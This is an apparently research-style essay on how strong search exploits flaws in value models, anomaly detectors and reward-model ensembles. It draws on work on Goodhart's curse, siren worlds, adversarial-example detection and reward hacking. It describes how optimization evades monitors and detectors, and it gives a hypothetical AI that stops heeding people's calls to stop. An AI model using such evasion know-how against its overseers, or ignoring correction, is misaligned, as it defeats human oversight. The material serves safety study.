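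Graded readings can do much better. Suppose ordinary plans have readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and misfires have readings with the same spread around 4.65. A single threshold would then catch 99% of misfires and flag 1% of ordinary plans, as before. A penalty with c = 1.29 lowers the average misfire's score by 6 points, which gives misfires and ordinary plans the same distribution of combined scores. The chosen plan is then a misfire only one time in 10,000, however many plans the planner compares. The penalty also weakens the search for high scores, so the winner among a million plans has an average U of about 3.0, down from 4.9.

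This success depends on every misfire looking unfamiliar, apart from some noise. If 1% of misfires give the same readings as ordinary plans, the penalty doesn't lower their scores on average, and they keep their advantage. The planner then carries out one of them about 12% of the time with a million plans and about 85% of the time with 100 million. A heavier penalty delays this, but it also makes U matter less. At the extreme, the planner ignores U and picks whichever plan looks most familiar.

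A penalty also puts more pressure on the detector than discarding does, because every drop in the reading raises a plan's combined score, whereas discarding gives no further benefit once the reading is below the threshold. In the version where the penalty works, the winner among a million plans has a reading about 3.8 standard deviations below the ordinary average. Developers are unlikely to have tested the detector on plans that look this familiar. If some kind of plan makes the detector read far too low, the search will tend to find it, for the same reason that it finds plans whose U is far too high.

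Strong search can let small errors in the combined score determine which plan it chooses. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant gives the example of drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner is close to 0 almost as often as it is close to 1. With 1,000, it is close to 1 about 93% of the time, and with 10,000, practically always. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 barely affects the results with ten numbers, but with 10,000 the winner is then practically always close to 0.

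### When the planner's own uncertainty is the detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument more generally in the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse*. Goodhart's curse combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. A planner that maximizes U, a proxy for the true values V, tends to find the places where U is higher than V, including places where the process for teaching it values worked badly.

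One proposed remedy is to make the planner uncertain about its goal and cautious wherever that uncertainty is large. Yudkowsky distinguishes the true value V from a formal target T, which the designers specify and hope will match V. T might be defined as the result of applying a learning procedure to labelled examples. U is the planner's current estimate of T. The planner's uncertainty about T serves as the breakdown detector, and the designers hope it will be highest where U differs from V.

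A search over very many plans will exploit any exceptions to this. Some exceptions will be plans where the planner has underestimated its uncertainty. Others will be plans where it knows T accurately but T itself is wrong. Learning more about T should make U a better estimate of T, but it doesn't correct T, and it removes the uncertainty that had kept the planner cautious.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains and make a mistake in the definition. At first the AI knows little about brains. It treats what people say and do as evidence about its target, so it heeds their warning that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the target, as defined, is best met by feeding people heroin. By then it has nothing more to learn about the target, so people shouting "stop" no longer change its estimate. The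 definition was wrong from the beginning, but the AI had known too little about brains to act on what it implied.

The same thing could happen with the captioned faces. Suppose the designers want smiles but accidentally define the target as the caption. A planner that has not yet worked out which feature counts will treat a frown captioned "happy" as doubtful. Once it is sure that the caption counts, it will stop doubting the frown, even though the designers still don't want it. In the million-plan example, this would be like raising the miss rate from 1% to 100%, which would cut the number of plans the planner could compare at a 1% risk from 10,000 to 100.

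Designers could try to give the planner uncertainty that it will never fully resolve. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence could settle what T is, people's protests wouldn't be strong evidence about it either. A planner cautious enough to avoid every bad plan might also never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and the search would exploit any mistakes in their judgment of which cases are safe.

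Knowing only that the score is imperfect does not help. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its score differs from the true value by an unknown error, where every possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel when the agent averages over them, so it maximizes the score just as it would if it trusted the score completely. To change its choices, the agent needs to know something about which plans have inflated scores. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian uncertainty fully overcomes even the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

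Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect a strong search to find high-scoring errors if they exist among the available plans, but it doesn't show how common or how bad those errors are. He concedes that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and he cites Garrabrant's observation that the highest score remains a good guide when the score and the true value are jointly normal.

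It also describes an asymmetry that might be a clue. An AI that maximizes smiles might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which involve very little happiness. An AI that maximizes real happiness would still produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only a 10^-30 fraction of the possible number. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that U (here, smiles) has many peaks. One of them is at the peak of V (here, happiness), where U is high for good reason, but U's highest peak is somewhere else, where V is low.

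*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a partial answer. If errors are independent of the true value, the result depends on how heavy the tail of the errors is. The post also gives reasons to doubt this independence, one being that complicated plans are likely both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article suggests that the curse arises mostly where the planner can adjust a high-dimensional input to produce whatever the value model rewards.

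### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Human inspection can fail in the same way. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that proposes possible futures for people to examine and approve. They apply every test they can think of and follow up on suspicious details. If the AI is malicious, it can design a siren world, which passes all their tests while hiding terrible suffering in places too complicated for anyone to check.

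Armstrong's main point is that the malicious designer isn't necessary. If such worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the world that does best under inspection could find one. It could also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, where nothing is deliberately hidden but everything serves to impress the inspector. Really happy people don't spend their days proving their happiness to a possible observer, so a good world will probably score lower than one full of puppets that do. Adding more layers of inspection doesn't solve this, because the search would then select for worlds that pass those layers too.

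Armstrong accepts that siren and marketing worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones, and says they are a threat only because they score so high. Suppose, as Armstrong does in a comment, that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10^102 worlds would then find about 100 acceptable worlds and would have only a one in 10^18 chance of including a dangerous one. The rule from the million-plan example applies here, with a miss rate of 100% for the dangerous worlds. The calculation also shows that a limited search can be both useful and safe if we know roughly how rare the two kinds of world are.

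Armstrong also suggests choosing among the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million possible worlds. That number is negligible if one world in 10^120 is dangerous, but far too large if one in a million is an undetected misfire, as in the earlier example.

One commenter raised a strong objection. Even if the inspection score and the true value peak in different places, the world with the highest score need not be worse than the average world that passes a lower bar. If score and value are unrelated among the passing worlds, the top scorer is on average as good as a random pick. Since people designed the inspection to track what they value, the top scorer should usually be better. A weaker search lets in more good worlds but also more bad ones, so the proportion of good ones need not improve.

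The commenter is right that different peaks alone don't show that strong search does harm. Bad worlds must also be more common among the highest-scoring worlds than among those that pass with lower scores. The million-plan example assumes this by giving misfires an average score of 6. Armstrong expects it because looking good and being good compete for resources. The world with the most bananas probably has no apples, and an AI that completely controls a world's inhabitants can make them look happier than free people would.

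Another commenter doubted that the competition is so severe, because many of the things people value go together. For example, a designer who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get a streamlined one without asking for it. Someone replied that this holds unless the optimizer first removes the air. Speed requires a streamlined shape only under ordinary conditions, and a wide enough search may include plans that change those conditions. The exchange doesn't settle how often valued things go together.

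The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose proposal had partly prompted the post, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would mean essentially solving the problem of specifying human values. Another commenter proposed measuring how bad the problem is by giving the system only half of the criteria, letting it optimize, and counting how often its results meet the other half.

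Armstrong later softened this position. A reader asked whether the post argued only against naive optimization, which designers could avoid by carefully modelling everything they know about their preferences and their uncertainty. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

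## What do adversarial examples show about detectors?

The million-plan example assumed that some misfires get past the detector. Research on image classifiers gives direct evidence of how easily a search can find such cases in real networks. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a trained model answer wrongly. It is usually a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. A detector of adversarial examples serves much the same purpose as a breakdown detector, because both should flag inputs on which the model's answer is unreliable.

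### Ten defences from 2017

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to classify such images correctly, so several research groups tried to flag them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They began with a strong search that did not take the detector into account. Where that wasn't enough, they searched for images that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would not flag. A dash in the table marks a test that was unnecessary or did not apply.

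| What the defence relied on | Search that ignored it | Search that took it into account |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class, learned from altered images | Caught 98.5% of altered digits | Always evaded, with changes 10% larger |
| A second network trained to recognize altered images | Caught 98% of altered digits | Always evaded, with changes about 10% larger |
| A second network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% of altered photographs, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with changes 34% larger |
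| Too much weight on the image's minor components | Worked on digits, found no difference in photographs | Evaded |
| A classifier that sees only the image's main components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary network |
| Unusual statistics in the inner layers | Caught 62% of altered digits, with 37% false alarms | – |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | – |
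| Low estimated density in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, failed on photographs | Evaded on digits too, with changes 86% larger |
| Answers that vary when random parts of the network are off | Caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs | Evaded 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on digits and about five times larger on photographs |
| Answers that change when the image is blurred | Undid 80% of the alterations to digits | Evaded, with changes no larger |

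The components in the table are patterns of pixels. The main ones account for most of the variation among images, and the minor ones account for very little. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. On the photographs, none of the ten defences forced the search to make changes that a person could see.

Some of the detectors relied on a real difference that was an accident of the dataset. In the digit collection, each digit sits in the middle of a slightly larger frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The search changed those pixels slightly, which explains the extra weight on the minor components. The difference disappeared on photographs, which have no such empty border.

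Of the ten detectors, the density detector is the closest to a familiarity score. On photographs, it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time, even though the search did not reward a typical appearance. A likely reason is that the detector measured density in the classifier's own features, and an image that the classifier mistakes for a truck may have ordinary truck features.

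The detector that switched off random parts of the network held up best. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed, and it still caught 60% of the altered images. A better-designed search then evaded it almost every time, so a detector's success against one search may only mean that the search was poor.

Combining detectors helped surprisingly little. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, from the same year, He, Wei and colleagues combined three of the ten detectors (the second network, the inner-layer network and the density detector) and rejected any photograph that any of them flagged. The average change needed to fool the classifier and pass all three rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible. Images built to evade the second network also evaded the inner-layer network 43% of the time and the density detector 96% of the time. The other two detectors therefore caught some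 of the images that the second network missed, but a search aimed at all three at once found images that none of them caught.

He and colleagues also tested a defence that compares the classifier's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it, and treats a large difference as suspicious. When their search for alterations took this defence into account, the altered photographs had an average suspicion score of 0.168, lower than the originals' average of 0.225.

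### Detection defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors are better, but the standard ones still fail when a search targets them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested four standard detectors on three image collections, aiming a separate search at each detector. Between 97% and 100% of the altered images got past the detectors. On the small colour photographs, a simple version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.0055, which means it rated the altered image as more familiar than the genuine one in more than 99% of pairs.

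Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network that judges whether the classifier's answer is plausible. It was trained on altered images produced by a search for ones that fool it. About 51% to 57% of new altered images got past it, compared with 99.8% for a version without that training. The benefit depended on the kind of change. The training images had a limit on how much any single pixel could change. When the limit was instead on the total change across all the pixels, about 95% of the altered images got past the detector on two of the three image collections, and 38% on the third.

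Language models have the same problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two sets of tests from 2025, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight published defences and more than 90% of the time against twelve others. It also reports that the defences that last tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even the simplest version of the problem, resisting small changes to images, as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

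### Why a good detector would imply a good classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging a doctored image is nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed, at least if computing time doesn't matter. The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance e on an original image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

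We can use any such system to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance e/2. Given an image z, the new classifier works as follows.

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose z is an altered copy of x, at most e/2 away, and the original system is robust on x. This means it accepts x and correctly labels every image it accepts within e of x. If step 1 gives z a label, the label is correct, because z is within e of x. If the system rejects z, step 2 must find an accepted image, because x itself is within e/2 of z. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also within e/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within e of x and its label is correct. The new classifier therefore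 gives the right answer in both cases.

The argument mirrors a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at e/2 can be used to build a system with rejection that is robust at e. The system rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within e/2 of it.

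Step 2 is far too slow to use in practice because it searches every image within a given distance. A slow robust classifier may still be possible, since human vision suggests that robust classification can be done. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers. He adds that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by running it for longer. A claim to detect attacks at distance e should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at distance e/2.

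Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector for the small colour photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another paper reported good detection of altered digits at distances up to 8.9. That is further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so a search within that limit could turn a 3 into a real 8.

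Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector. When robustness is mathematically proven, the results for detection and classification match almost exactly. The best proven detector had 37% robust accuracy at a given distance, and the best proven classifier had 39% at half that distance.

The reduction requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and it doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. But it is relevant to value concepts. If a detector caught every misreading of "happy" within some distance of the training pictures, it could be turned into a corrected concept of "happy" that was slow to compute but reliable up to half that distance. Designers who can't train a system to learn the concept that well should be wary of assuming that their detector catches its failures.

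### When the real class changes and the features don't

Tramèr's definition assumes that a small alteration leaves the real class unchanged, so the only danger is that the classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure, which they call excessive invariance, where the real class changes but the network's answer doesn't.

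To find such cases, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that discards no information, so they could run it backwards from its last layer to the original image. Its answer depends on only one number per class in that layer. They took these numbers from one image and all the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search produced nearly the same result in an ordinary network. By combining numbers from different images, they could give almost any image the content of another class without changing the classifier's answer.

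They trace the problem to the usual way of training classifiers, which rewards a network for predicting the label. Once a few features predict the label well, training does little to make the network use the rest. The unused information was still there, and for the digits, a new classifier trained only on the unused numbers was more accurate than the original one.

Suppose a value model turns a situation x into features f(x), and a breakdown detector computes its familiarity score from those features alone. If f(x) = f(x′), the detector must give x and x′ the same score, whatever formula or threshold it uses. Training the detector on more data won't change this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that such methods test whether an input's features are atypical rather than whether the input is new, so some of their errors are irreducible.

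In the captioned-faces example, the Mahalanobis detector easily caught a frown captioned "happy" when its inputs included both the smile and the caption. Now suppose its only inputs are the features of a value model that has learned to use captions and ignore faces. The frown then gets the same low anomaly score as a smile with that caption, because the detector receives no information about the face.

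Jacobsen and colleagues ran a similar test with digits. In one version, every training image of a given digit had the same kind of textured background, so the background revealed the digit, as the captions reveal the answer. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images. When the researchers paired digits and backgrounds at random, it got 88% wrong, close to the 90% expected from guessing. In another version, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit during training. Removing that pixel raised the error rate from 0 to 74%.

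They also devised a training method that penalizes the network for leaving information about the class in the unused numbers. This reduced the error of their reversible network from 74% to 60% with random backgrounds and from 57% to 35% with the missing pixel, but the network still relied heavily on the planted clue.

Making a model more robust in the usual sense can make this failure worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter the real class. Training a model to ignore every change below a certain size also teaches it to ignore the small changes that alter the class.

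A detector can avoid inheriting the value model's blind spots by reading something else, such as the raw input, an earlier layer or the unused numbers. It might then detect the frown, but it must still represent faces and captions well enough to detect the mismatch. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors working directly on pixels were too simple to be effective.

### Errors inside the training distribution

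A detector that measures novelty perfectly can still miss errors, because some errors occur on inputs that aren't novel. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task simple enough to show this. The data evenly cover two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A network has to classify each point by the sphere it lies on.

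Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors while staying exactly on the sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Every point on a sphere is equally likely under the training distribution, including the ones that the network gets wrong. A perfect density estimate would therefore assign the errors the same density as every other point. To flag them, a detector would need information about where the network is wrong, which novelty doesn't provide.

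A simpler network trained on the same task shows how such errors arise. It computes a weighted sum of a point's squared coordinates along 500 axes chosen during training, and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the sum is greater than 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights are between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^-20. A random point's length is spread across all the axes, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out.

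This averaging doesn't happen for a point that lies along a single axis. If that axis has a weight of 1.2, a point on the inner sphere gives a sum of 1.2, and the network places it on the outer sphere. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but a search guided by the network's score can move directly toward one.

This also shows that counting candidates can understate optimization pressure. The 20 million random points contained no errors, while searches of at most 1,000 steps routinely found them. If errors make up less than one ten-millionth of the sphere, a search that always ends at an error has a KL divergence of more than 16 nats from random sampling. Best-of-N would need tens of millions of candidates to match that. The rule that Npm must stay well below one holds for independent random draws, so a planner that improves its plans step by step could reach situations that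 detectors miss in far fewer steps than the rule implies.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on the sphere can't all be far from typical points. If a classifier has accuracy p on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The reason is geometric. Gathering all the errors into a cap around one pole keeps them as far as possible from everything else. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far down. Greater accuracy helps only slowly. With one error in 10 million points, the limit is still only about 0.23.

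Real data are less extreme than the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues found that the geometry of digit images doesn't force errors to be nearby. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but had an average distance of 6.59. Even on the spheres, the simpler network learned all 500 weights correctly when it had unlimited data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

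Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a different explanation. Real data may occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, with many directions leading away from it. A classifier that is right on the data can then be wrong on inputs just outside that part. Such inputs are unfamiliar, so a good enough novelty measure could in principle catch them. The spheres example shows that errors can also occur on familiar inputs, but not how common these errors are in real systems.

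### How far does a planner resemble an attacker?

A planner that is only looking for high scores can still select for plans that get past a detector, much as people do when they make adversarial examples to fool a model. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, trying to evade a detector meant adding a term to the score that rewarded images for passing it. A planner that subtracts a novelty penalty has the same kind of term in its score. One that discards flagged plans and keeps looking also selects for plans that pass, but more crudely. A planner that searches on U alone is more like the search that ignored the detectors, which had widely varying results. One detector caught 95% of the altered photographs, while another rated most of them as more typical than the originals.

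A planner can also reach only the situations its actions can produce. An attacker can set each pixel separately, but a household robot can change what its camera sees only by moving itself and the things around it. The robot probably couldn't arrange a room to produce most of the images that would fool its value model. This limit may remove a large share of the misfires, though nobody seems to have measured how many. It offers less protection when the plan is itself a text, a program or an image, because the planner then chooses every word or pixel. For text, though, Rando and colleagues noted in 2025 that automatic search is inefficient because words are discrete, and that people were still finding better attacks than programs were.

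Attackers of image classifiers usually keep their changes small, but a planner has no original image to stay close to, which weakens some of the evidence above. Tramèr's reduction concerns altered copies of ordinary inputs, so it doesn't directly limit how well a detector can do against entirely new plans. Large changes may also be easier for a person to notice.

But the extra freedom also helps the search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that watches for suspicious sequences of queries. An adaptive attack got past it only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper counts as a failure because the image no longer looks natural. A planner whose score doesn't reward natural-looking results could still use the same noisy image.

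Finally, a planner may have no access to the detector, but lack of access did little to stop the attackers. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data, and 98% of the images that fooled the copy also fooled the original. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool publicly available models. The same images often misled commercial systems whose inner workings they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

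Those attackers deliberately built or chose a stand-in for the hidden model. A planner has no reason to do this, but its value model U may act as a stand-in for the detector anyway. If the detector reads U's features or learned from the same examples, a plan that exploits an error in U may exploit the same error in the detector.

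## Does disagreement among value models give a warning?

A detector that reads the value model's own features can miss whatever those features leave out. Comparing several value models might avoid this, since models trained separately should agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones. A planner could then treat disagreement as a warning.

Reward models do disagree in this way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to make reward models that judge summaries. On cases like the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when each picked the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings differed more as reinforcement learning moved the summaries away from the training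 data.

Reward models can also disagree on ordinary questions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave very different scores to one plain answer about who created Superman. They propose moving a chatbot less towards answers whose scores vary a lot. In a simulated choice among three options, this cut the chance of doing worse than a random pick from 39% to 0.15%. Their theory assumes that each score's error is random and averages zero, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all the models make.

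### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when models share part of their error. They call the value models judges. For a given task, judge j's score for plan x is

V(x) + b_j + e_j(x),

where b_j is a constant offset and e_j(x) is an error that varies from plan to plan and averages zero over the candidates. The offset cannot change which plan wins, but the error can.

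Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The planner ranks plans by the judges' mean score. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and that mean, assuming that the judges have the same offset. Then:

- the variance of the mean error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J
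- the effective number of judges is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The first formula comes from squaring the mean error, which gives J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², all divided by J². Disagreement is the rest of σ². The effective number is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally reliable.

With five judges, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the mean error has a variance of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The expected disagreement is 0.4, and the five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Each judge's error can be split into a shared part and a separate part, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging reduces the variance of the separate part to 0.1 but leaves that of the shared part at 0.5. However many judges are added, the variance of the mean error stays above 0.5 and the effective number of judges stays below two.

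| Error correlation | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

If the judges are equally accurate in every row, the panels that disagree least have the least reliable means. But low disagreement can also occur because the judges are accurate. Five independent judges with an error variance of only 0.1 would show the same disagreement of 0.08 as the panel with a correlation of 0.9, but the error of their mean would have a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.92.

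### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing in the judges' scores can separate these cases. Take any function h(x) that averages zero over the candidates. Suppose that the true value is really V(x) + h(x), and that each judge's error is really e_j(x) − h(x). The two changes cancel:

(V(x) + h(x)) + b_j + (e_j(x) − h(x)) = V(x) + b_j + e_j(x).

Every judge gives every plan the same score as before, so disagreement and all other statistics computed from the scores also stay the same. But the mean error has changed by h(x), which could be large on the plans that matter.

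Suppose that five judges in the captioned-faces example have all learned to read captions. They all give a high score to a frown captioned "happy". Five perfectly accurate judges would give the same scores if the designers had wanted a caption reader, so the scores, like the training labels, don't show whether the designers wanted the judges to read faces or captions.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but disagreement could still be useful in practice, because shared errors might tend to occur on the same plans as separate ones. If both parts of the error were three times larger on unfamiliar plans, for example, the expected disagreement there would rise from 0.4 to 3.6, and a detector could easily pick those plans out. The usefulness of disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the plans that fool all the judges also make them disagree, and only an outside measure of true value or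 some assumption about how errors arise can settle that.

### What search does to a panel

The overstatement of a winning plan is the amount by which its mean score exceeds its true value. Leaving out the constant offset, Afrin and Shihab show that for the best of N candidates it averages at most

√(2v log N),

where v is the variance of the mean error in the normal case. This is the earlier bound on the largest of N errors, scaled to the panel. The winner's true value also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

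For 32 candidates, the bound is 2.63 with one judge and 2.04 with the five judges above. With those five judges, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound reaches 2.63 at about 320 candidates. It would reach 2.63 at 1,024 candidates with unlimited judges at the same correlation, and at 33 million with five independent judges.

The bound assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Measuring the errors' variances and correlations doesn't show that they meet this assumption. If a planner uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the errors must also average zero and have light tails given everything the planner has already seen. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training against the judges can break this condition by moving the system into situations where the judges are no longer calibrated.

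Search can also produce an overrated plan without increasing disagreement. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair of judges has the same error correlation of 0.5, the differences between the judges' scores carry no information about their mean error. If true values are also independent of the errors and have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of 512 plans is overrated by about 1.4, and about 1.2 of that is shared error. The judges' expected disagreement about that plan is 0.4, the same as for a random plan.

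### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small-scale test on real reward models, using five judges from three model families. They formed all 31 possible panels of one to five judges. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems and was right only about 3% of the time. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the methods for combining scores, 80 to estimate the errors and 120 for the final test.

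Ensembling helped a little. With 32 candidates, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overrated the answers it chose by less. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Ranking by the plain mean found a correct answer for 12 of those 44, and the judge that had done best on other data found one for 9. The most successful alternatives, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, found 13. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable.

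An earlier audit estimated that four judges from the three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and any error in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel. In a simulation where the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, using a reference model with an error variance of 1 raised the estimated variance to 1.626.

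The method corrects for this with two anchors, which are reference measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. For each prompt, it takes two candidates and computes how much more the panel overrates one than the other, according to each anchor. Half the average product of these two differences estimates the variance of the mean error. Offsets cancel in the differences, and the anchors' errors cancel in the average. In the simulation, the estimate was 0.623.

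Adding a margin for sampling error turns the estimate into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the harm from search. On the maths problems, the first anchor was an exact check of the answer and the second was a separate reward model. The certificate was valid but uninformative. With correct answers worth 1 and wrong ones worth 0, it guaranteed only that the chosen answer was at most 1 worse than the best, which is true of any choice. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, while the margin from 80 pairs of answers was 0.61. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

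Suitable anchors may be hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they had a slight tendency to rank answers in opposite orders.

The audit covered one kind of task, one weak generator and at most 32 candidates. It provides little evidence about panels of much stronger models or about heavy optimization.

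### Ensembles under stronger optimization

Early work had already raised doubts about whether disagreement tracks error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model. They generated the labels with a separate model, so they knew exactly how wrong each prediction was. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. When they trained on real human comparisons of summaries, selecting comparisons by disagreement worked no better than selecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

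A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got a much more hopeful result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models, sometimes after deliberately flipping 25% of the training labels, and used a larger model as a stand-in for true value. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates. The stand-in's score never fell when they ranked candidates by the lowest of the five scores or by the mean minus a penalty for their variance. With flipped labels, it eventually fell when they ranked by the plain mean. Reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent a decline.

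One likely reason for this success is that the stand-in had also labelled the training data. The wrong labels were random, so they contained no consistent bias for all five models to learn. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that optimizing against the average of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, it approaches whatever is best under the biased average.

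Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and found such biases. Ensembles did help, particularly when their members came from separate pretraining runs. On the summarization task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with one that didn't. But some faults got past every member:

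- About half of the chatbot's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

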